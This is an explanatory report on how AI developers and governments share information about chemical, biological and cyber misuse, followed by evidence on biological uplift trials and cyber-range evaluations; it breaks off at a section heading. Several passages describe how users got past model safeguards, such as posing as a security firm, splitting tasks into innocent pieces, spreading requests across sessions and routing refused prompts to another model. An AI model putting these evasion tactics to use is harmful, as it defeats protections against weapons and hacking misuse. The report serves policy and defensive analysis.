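# How AI developers and governments share information on chemical, biological and cyber misuse

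## What is shared, between whom, and why

AI developers and governments exchange information about attempts to use AI models for chemical weapons, biological weapons and hacking. Because developers run the models, they can see much of what people ask for. Governments hold intelligence on weapons programmes, criminal groups and foreign hackers, much of it secret. The information they share ranges from a tip to the police about one customer to a classified briefing on what a new model can do. Most of this exchange is voluntary, most of the channels are American, and the ones built specifically for AI date from 2023 or later.

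### Models and safeguards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples include models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. The same model can help a student with an essay, write software and help a laboratory plan experiments, so a developer cannot eliminate the dangerous uses by removing a feature.

Developers add safeguards to stop or detect misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they monitor how people use it and check who is opening accounts. Many also run classifiers, which are automated filters that flag prompts and answers that are probably harmful so that the developer can block them or have a person review them.

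A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, and it need not be technical. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that auditors for the US Congress used common techniques to get past the safeguards of four widely used platforms, though the attacks they asked about involved explosives, firearms and a drone.

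A harder problem is that many requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Information that would help someone make a biological weapon may also help someone else make a vaccine. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical fields. It adds that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since careful ones make every request look like ordinary science. Some users may not know the purpose of their work themselves. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In such a case, even a good filter that examines only the text of a request would find no evidence of the harmful purpose.

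### Who knows what

Judging a dual-use request requires knowing about the person who made it. A question about a toxin reads the same whether it comes from a pharmacology student or from someone the police already suspect of planning a poisoning. The developer has the conversation but rarely knows about the person's purchases, contacts or criminal record. A police force or intelligence agency may know about all of these but not that the conversation took place. Either set of information may seem unremarkable without the other.

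One of Anthropic's cases shows the limits of what a developer can learn on its own. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to its models from countries where it offers no service. But "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Dustin Volz of the New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). A government with sources inside the institute might have known,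 or at least known more. Anthropic passed its findings to government authorities and to the other AI companies affected, and mentions no reply from the authorities.

Anthropic's view of the conversations was also incomplete. The platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep the content of exchanges, and it sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. Other users in the same report, who were working on conventional weapons, spread their requests over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project. A developer also sees only the use of its own models, a limit that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 account of the hacking campaign. Information about misuse is therefore divided among competing companies as well as between companies and the state.

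Governments also lack information that developers may have. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally relied on recovered hardware and public sources to learn about foreign weapons programmes, whereas a developer may now see the work as it happens. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. A satellite or radar might have detected the launch, but the chat logs contained the engineers' own discussion of what went wrong.

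These accounts are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company can check them against the underlying conversations. Two former US officials did read the biological findings before publication. One of them, Andrew Weber, who once oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told Volz that they showed state-sponsored weapons developers at work. That goes further than Anthropic, which expressly does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The difference between the two readings suggests how little anyone can conclude from the conversations without outside knowledge.

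Expertise, like evidence, is unevenly spread. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security study by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), observes that a handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge of advanced AI but lack both national security expertise and a commercial reason to manage risks to the nation. An official who could read every suspicious conversation might still need the developer to explain what the model could do, while the developer might worry about the wrong attackers.

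Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she writes that companies need government threat intelligence so that they can design protections against real dangers instead of theoretical ones. She writes that agencies need quick, consistent reports of suspicious behaviour, with sensitive details removed, so that they can connect the reports with what they already know.

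Hersman's example of how badly things go without such sharing is from June 2026. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, along with Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak that prompted it narrow. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June. In Hersman's view, they had no shared facts to argue from and made up the rules as they went. She is arguing for a new government centre to fix this, so the episode suits her case, but it does seem that exchanging technical evidence earlier could have narrowed the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was.

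### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who discuss this subject often use "sharing" and "reporting" as if they were the same thing. The clearest attempt to separate them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes three activities:

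| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several directions at once | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the damage |
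| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

Information sharing is distinct from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a developer's staff discover a new way around the filter on biological questions, and nobody has used it yet. They are sharing information if they describe it to colleagues at other companies and to a government agency, and hear in return what those people have seen. If an outsider then finds the same method and causes harm serious enough to meet a legal definition, the formal notice the company sends to the authority is an incident report. The incident response consists of fixing the filter, banning the accounts and helping whoever was hurt, and it may begin well before the company files the report.

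The Forum mainly warns against rules that tie voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting. If describing a problem in a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty to report it, a company has a reason to wait until it is sure, or to say nothing at all. Companies would first stop sharing early and uncertain information, such as near misses, odd patterns of use, and weaknesses that might turn out to be trivial. Much of this information falls below any sensible threshold for a formal report, so it would not be shared through any other channel.

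A poorly designed reporting duty also does damage. If "incident" is defined very broadly, the authority receives so many notices that the few important ones are hard to find. A vague definition leads each company to apply its own standard, so the reports can't be compared. If the deadline forces companies to name a cause before they have found it, they will guess. The government also needs people who can act on the reports.

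The Forum represents the companies that would carry these duties, and it argues from incentives without citing a case in which an AI company withheld information for this reason. The incentive is still plausible. Hersman, who does not write for the industry, asks for much the same protection. She wants barriers that stop officials from using shared threat data to punish the company that supplied it, and a legal safe harbour that shields companies from liability when they share in good faith.

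A legal duty triggered by sharing information gives companies a reason to stay silent. A duty to report serious incidents doesn't create this problem, because it applies whether or not a company has shared anything beforehand. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to fall short as companies have more to lose from openness, and they want the US government to have a plan for compulsory sharing ready. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's reporting duty is partly meant to reduce the imbalance of information between AI companies and government. A law can require companies to report serious events and still protect voluntary sharing of everything else, provided that voluntary sharing doesn't itself trigger the duty.

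Referrals, in which a developer tells the police about a particular user, are a common kind of disclosure, but they fit none of the Forum's columns well and need their own route and rules. Like an incident report, a referral goes one way and follows a specific event. Yet in the United States the company usually decides whether to make one, as with information sharing. Hersman's barriers would not suit referrals either, because she wants to keep shared data away from punitive law enforcement, which is often the purpose of a referral.

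### Four flows of information

Cyber defenders have traded warnings for decades. In the United States, they do so partly through industry membership bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and companies that take part have had legal protection since the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. AI developers took up the idea in July 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum began work with a mandate to set up secure channels among companies, governments and others, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

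Sorted by who tells whom, the exchanges on AI misuse fall into four flows.

| Flow | What passes | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to authority, about a user | What a person or group did with the model | Anthropic finds hackers using Claude, bans their accounts, warns affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| Developer to developer | Jailbreaks, attackers' methods, worrying capabilities | Anthropic publishes several jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum helps to alert researchers at other member companies |
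| Developer to government, about a model | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail | A company briefs an agency on early results from staff who attack its model to find weaknesses |
| Government to developer | Intelligence about who is seeking to do harm, and how | An agency gives a company a summary of a hostile group's methods with the secret sources removed, and the company adjusts its classifiers |

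The hacking case and the jailbreak alert are real events. The Forum describes the briefing as a possibility, and the intelligence summary illustrates a practice that Hersman recommends.

Of the kinds of information shared, information about users most directly affects a person's privacy and liberty, and companies have shared it unevenly. In the hacking case, Anthropic suspected a Chinese state group of attacking roughly thirty organisations and was in contact with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. By contrast, OpenAI banned users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons but did not tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that IBTimes UK summarises in *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI says it goes to law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm, and US law does not generally require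 it to do more.

Developers share information with each other because a ban at one company achieves little if the user opens an account at another, as the chikungunya platform did automatically. Over time, sharing can also help developers update their safety policies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 academic paper, gives the example of a developer that revises its policy after learning of a new capability or risk elsewhere. The Forum's members signed an agreement on such exchanges in March 2025.

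The US government has begun to build a more formal process than briefings for getting information about the models themselves. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Classification lets officials test a model against real threats, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how they reach their conclusions.

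What governments tell developers is the least visible part of this exchange. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, lists "intelligence partners" among the sources of their leads but does not identify them. Secrecy is part of the reason so little is public, and it also limits how much governments share. Few company employees hold security clearances, clearing more of them is slow, and many of the people who build the models are not US citizens. Hersman therefore proposes a small core of cleared experts and versions of each intelligence product at a lower classification level. In *After Mythos*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposes that the office of the US Director of National Intelligence become the federal hub for information on AI risk.

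The need to share information is greater in biology than in cyber. Cyber attacks are common, so defenders have many examples to compare and organisations through which to compare them. Biological attacks are rare, and what governments know about the people who might attempt one is highly secret. Hersman finds no established mechanism for government and industry to share this information.

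## How much frontier models help people make biological and chemical weapons

A warning that someone has asked a chatbot about a dangerous virus matters more if the answer could have helped them make a weapon. Researchers call such help uplift. Models clearly improve people's answers to difficult written questions in biology. The only large laboratory trial found no significant gain for people without training, but it was too small to rule out a moderate gain and used models from mid-2025. Researchers have done very little to measure uplift for chemical weapons.

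### Defining uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources they have. Since almost anyone can search the web, the usual comparison is with the internet alone. Researchers give one group the internet and a model, give another group only the internet, and record how many people in each group succeed. They can then subtract one success rate from the other or divide one by the other, and the two results can leave very different impressions.

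| Succeed with the internet alone | Succeed with a model as well | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 500 in 1,000 | 750 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 25 percentage points |

How many more people succeed with a model's help depends on the success rate without it, as well as on how much the model multiplies that rate. Among a thousand people who try, quadrupling a success rate of 0.1% adds three successes, while raising a rate of 50% by half adds 250. Even three may be far too many if each could start an epidemic. The danger also depends on how many people try, which no uplift trial measures and which intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate than developers.

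How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. An undergraduate who has never worked in a laboratory needs help with almost everything, while a trained virologist may lack only one piece of specialist knowledge. Researchers therefore distinguish novice uplift from expert uplift, and a result for one is poor evidence about the other.

They also separate knowledge from hands-on skill. Someone can write a sound plan and still ruin the experiment, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. One example is judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

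### Written tests

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed it and in 2025 gave portions of it to about three dozen leading experts. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The latest models score between 55% and 61% when they take the test alone.

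Those scores measure what a model knows, but uplift depends on what a person can get out of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of difficult computer-based problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. People with access to models from several companies were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the test sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three.

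The 4.16 ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the novices' base rate. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter critique of the study, puts accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. These rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4, so they aren't the exact figures behind 4.16, but they indicate the scale. By these figures, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, and novices with models still got roughly five in six answers wrong.

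The marking was strict, which is one reason even experts scored low. Many questions listed between four and ten statements, and the person had to identify all the correct ones. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what they could do with more time. The novices' scores could have been pushed up because the participants knew which group they were in and a few found some of the questions posted online.

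Despite those reservations, the gap between the two groups of novices is too wide to dismiss. The control group did much worse, even though everyone in it could search the web.

Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves. Part of that gap arose because the novices had older models. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern elsewhere in their results and concluded that people were not getting the most out of the models. If so, uplift could rise without any new model, as people learn to use the existing ones better. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work.

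### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about an experiment is very different from performing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much LLMs help novices do laboratory work, in the largest trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI models. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off,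 so refusals by the classifiers can't explain the result.

Participants worked on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. No step involved a dangerous pathogen. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a benign virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave each participant an objective, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions on how to do the work. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

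Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The uplift is minus 1.4 percentage points as a difference, or 0.79 as a ratio. Neither figure shows that models made people worse, because the groups differed by only one success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

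The interval is wide because almost everybody failed. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply a ratio of a little over two, which the trial did not rule out. With or without AI, novices found the work much harder than the researchers and forecasters had expected. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to roughly 12%.

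The models appeared slightly more helpful on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

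After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies success on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any positive effect is 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is still the best available estimate of how much AI helps novices with hands-on work. For similar people using similar models, AI assistance now looks unlikely to multiply success on a task by more than about 2.6.

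The estimate doesn't apply much beyond the conditions of the trial. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from beginning to end. None of them had serious training. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and several generations of models have followed. No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case.

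The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A null result suits its members, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers had also registered the main outcome in advance, so they had little room to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### Public information and hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that there is little reason to worry about chatbots helping people make biological weapons, because the information is already public and the real barrier is laboratory skill.

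*Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who test chatbots. One, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had given him steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that such outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm. Conversations like Relman's can't settle the dispute, because he is an expert and nobody compared the chatbot's answers with what he could have found by searching.

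A fact can be public and still be hard to find or to connect with other facts. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and receiving a synthesised answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The Zhang study, which he worked on, supports this at least for written problems, because its control group scored poorly despite having access to public information.

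The argument about skill is harder to answer. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that a model can help with research and planning. Most of the remaining work is physical, and every step has to succeed. A project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds less than 1% of the time. If a model made one of those steps certain, the project would still succeed only about 1.6% of the time.

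A model that helped a little with every step would make a much larger difference. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 71%, the 1.42 ratio from the laboratory trial, would increase the chance of completing the project more than elevenfold, to about 9%. About nine in ten attempts would still fail. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't, since a careful worker tends to do well at all of them. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so their estimates don't show gains compounding across tasks. Olvera's pessimism about untrained attackers' chances therefore looks reasonable for now, but that depends on models continuing to help with only a few of the steps.

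The trial also suggests that lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, which involves a lot of analysis and choice. Models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

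SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, they too found frequent bad advice, and concluded that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A better model could give better advice without users becoming more skilful, but it is unknown how far newer models have done so.

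Some physical barriers would remain even if a chatbot's advice were perfect. The participants had a working laboratory and a stocked inventory, which an attacker would have to obtain. These barriers are lower than they used to be, because people can buy synthetic DNA commercially and contract out parts of the laboratory work. It makes sense for governments to monitor those purchases as well as chatbots.

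### Trained users

None of this evidence covers people who already have laboratory skills. The scientists behind the chikungunya grant application, for example, worked in a research institute and presumably already knew how to culture cells. For a state programme or a well-funded group, how much models help experts is more relevant than how much they help novices.

The controlled evidence on experts comes mainly from developers and concerns written plans. In a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students that OpenAI published in 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 found a significant effect. Biologists with doctorates scored 64% on average with a model and 37% with the internet alone, though even the best plans fell short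 of being fully viable. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so they don't establish a trend by themselves, but they are consistent with the general improvement in models.

Experts may gain more from a model's help. When specialists tested one of Anthropic's models in 2026, it made errors of scale and presented guesses as actual figures. People who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch the mistakes, while others carried them forward. Experts can also ask questions precisely enough to get useful answers. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists, so it is unclear whether their advantage carries over to laboratory work.

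### What developers decided

Developers have to choose safeguards before the evidence is complete, so their policies set thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the policy calls for stronger protections once a model might have it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave serious help with biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people with access to the model planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in that trial as notable, and add that earlier uplift studies typically had samples of about 8 to 10 people. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability.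 Google also strengthened its precautions that year. According to Hindustan Times, all three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

Claude Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial that began a month later and found no significant uplift. Anthropic had been unable to rule out serious help, based partly on written plans, while Hong and colleagues looked for proof of help with physical work. Both findings can easily be true of the same model. A threshold decision is therefore weak evidence that a model has made an attack easier, and governments should not treat it as a measurement of that effect.

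Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. The company judged that it had not reached CB-2, but was less sure than it had been about earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic states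 in the summary of the September card that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it describes the threshold as hard to judge with full confidence and the classification as conservative.

The September decision drew on several kinds of test, most of them on an earlier version of the model without safeguards.

| Test | Who did the work | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
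| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Outside and in-house specialists using the model | A scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (like a world-leading expert) | Median of 2 |
| Designing a new or enhanced agent | Anthropic's own science fellows using the model | A scale of how feasible the plan was | Marginally feasible |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Teams of general biologists using the model | Teams with plant-disease specialists, also using the model | Graders could not reliably tell them apart |
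| Virology Capabilities Test | The model alone | Human experts, who averaged 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Two long virology planning tasks | The model alone | A preset mark of 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |

None of these tests compares people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet, so they measure capability and expert opinion rather than uplift as defined above. The specialists' ratings come closest to measuring uplift, but each rater had to imagine what an ordinary search would have produced.

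The crop exercise produced the most interesting result for CB-2. It used a defensive task as a proxy for offensive work. Teams without the relevant expertise largely made up for lacking it, and the strongest of them outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise can't confirm this because every team had the model, and finding a flaw in a defensive plan may not resemble building a weapon. Still, a model that lets general biologists perform like specialists in one field does part of what the CB-2 definition describes.

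Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2 mainly because it produces few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. No specialist gave it the top score of 4. The conclusion seems reasonable on the published evidence, but it rests on the opinions of a few people. Outside specialists took part in the tests, but the company reports no independent review of its chemical and biological judgement, although it reports one from METR for the risk of automated AI research. A government laboratory with its own weapons specialists could carry out such a review if the developer shared the version of the model without safeguards.

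Ordinary customers do not receive that version. The public model, Fable 5.1, has filters that block high-risk biology, and Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The capability results therefore indicate what an attacker might gain by jailbreaking the model or stealing its files, not what the public product will normally do.

### Chemical weapons

Anthropic uses one threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI rates them in one category, but results from biology don't automatically apply to chemistry. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so an attacker has to make enough of it, and international and national rules restrict many of the ingredients. Help with planning could matter more or less than it does in biology, and only tests in chemistry can show which.

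People still often cite *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022), which describes an experiment from before the first version of ChatGPT. The researchers took a model that their company used to design medicines and made it seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known nerve agents. This showed that specialists could easily redirect a specialised tool, which was an important warning at the time. But the researchers made none of the molecules, did not test whether anyone could, and had no comparison group, so they did not measure uplift. The model was also a different kind of software from the chatbots that developers now monitor.

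More recent chemical evidence is scarce. The laboratory trial and the Zhang study covered only biology. Press reports in July 2026 that ChatGPT users had asked about poisons are evidence of interest, but they don't show how much the answers helped. In the September tests of Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts rated the model on the same scale from 0 to 4 as the biologists. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

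With only three raters, the finding depends on which average is used. Their median score is 3, above the biologists' median of 2, but their mean is 2. Replacing one expert could move either figure by a full point. The raters may have disagreed because they considered different scenarios, used the model differently or applied different standards, and three scores are too few to tell which. All of the automated weapons tests in the same assessment concern biology, so Anthropic's decisions about chemical weapons rest on much less evidence than the shared threshold suggests.

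## How much frontier models help attackers break into computer systems

Frontier models can now take over simulated company networks without human help, and the best can take over even strongly protected ones. There is less evidence that they help unskilled attackers. Evidence that they have increased the number of real attacks is recent and incomplete.

### Why hacking is easier to test

Researchers need only computers to test how well a model can hack, whereas a biology trial needs a laboratory, weeks of people's time and harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. They build a copy of a company network, give the model a goal and record what it does. A successful attack harms nobody, and the researchers can reset the network and run the test again. The result is rarely in dispute, because the model either took control of the network or didn't. One long run of a simulated attack can cost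 less than $100.

These tests usually measure what a model can do alone, rather than how much it helps an attacker, which is called uplift. The two are closer in hacking than in biology, because hacking is done on computers and a model that can carry out a whole attack leaves less for its user to do. But the user still has to find a model that won't refuse the request, choose a target, and use the access to get money or secrets.

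The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from the British science ministry (DSIT). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran those tests, found that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks.

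Each challenge tests a single skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack.

### The simulated attacks

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus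 4.6.

| Range | Model | Reported | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
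| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six completions is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable models could easily differ by that much over ten attempts each. Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial network, provides better evidence because no model had finished it before the later version of Mythos Preview did so three times. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model once may soon have an outdated view of what it can do.

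The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a planted route through it, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from a US security company and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

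In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But it never solved Zero Energy, a hardened network. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That is fair for this range, since a larger budget or a human guide might improve the models' performance, but they might do worse against a real company.

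### How fast the models are improving

To measure the trend, AISI estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a set of narrow cyber challenges, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models reflected a faster trend or a one-off jump.

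The exact figures are uncertain. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test is now too easy to measure the best models accurately. For most tasks, the completion times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates every model's ability.

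The rapid pace does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In a separate study with ten professional security experts, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups used different tasks and success rates, which makes their similar estimates more credible.

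### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

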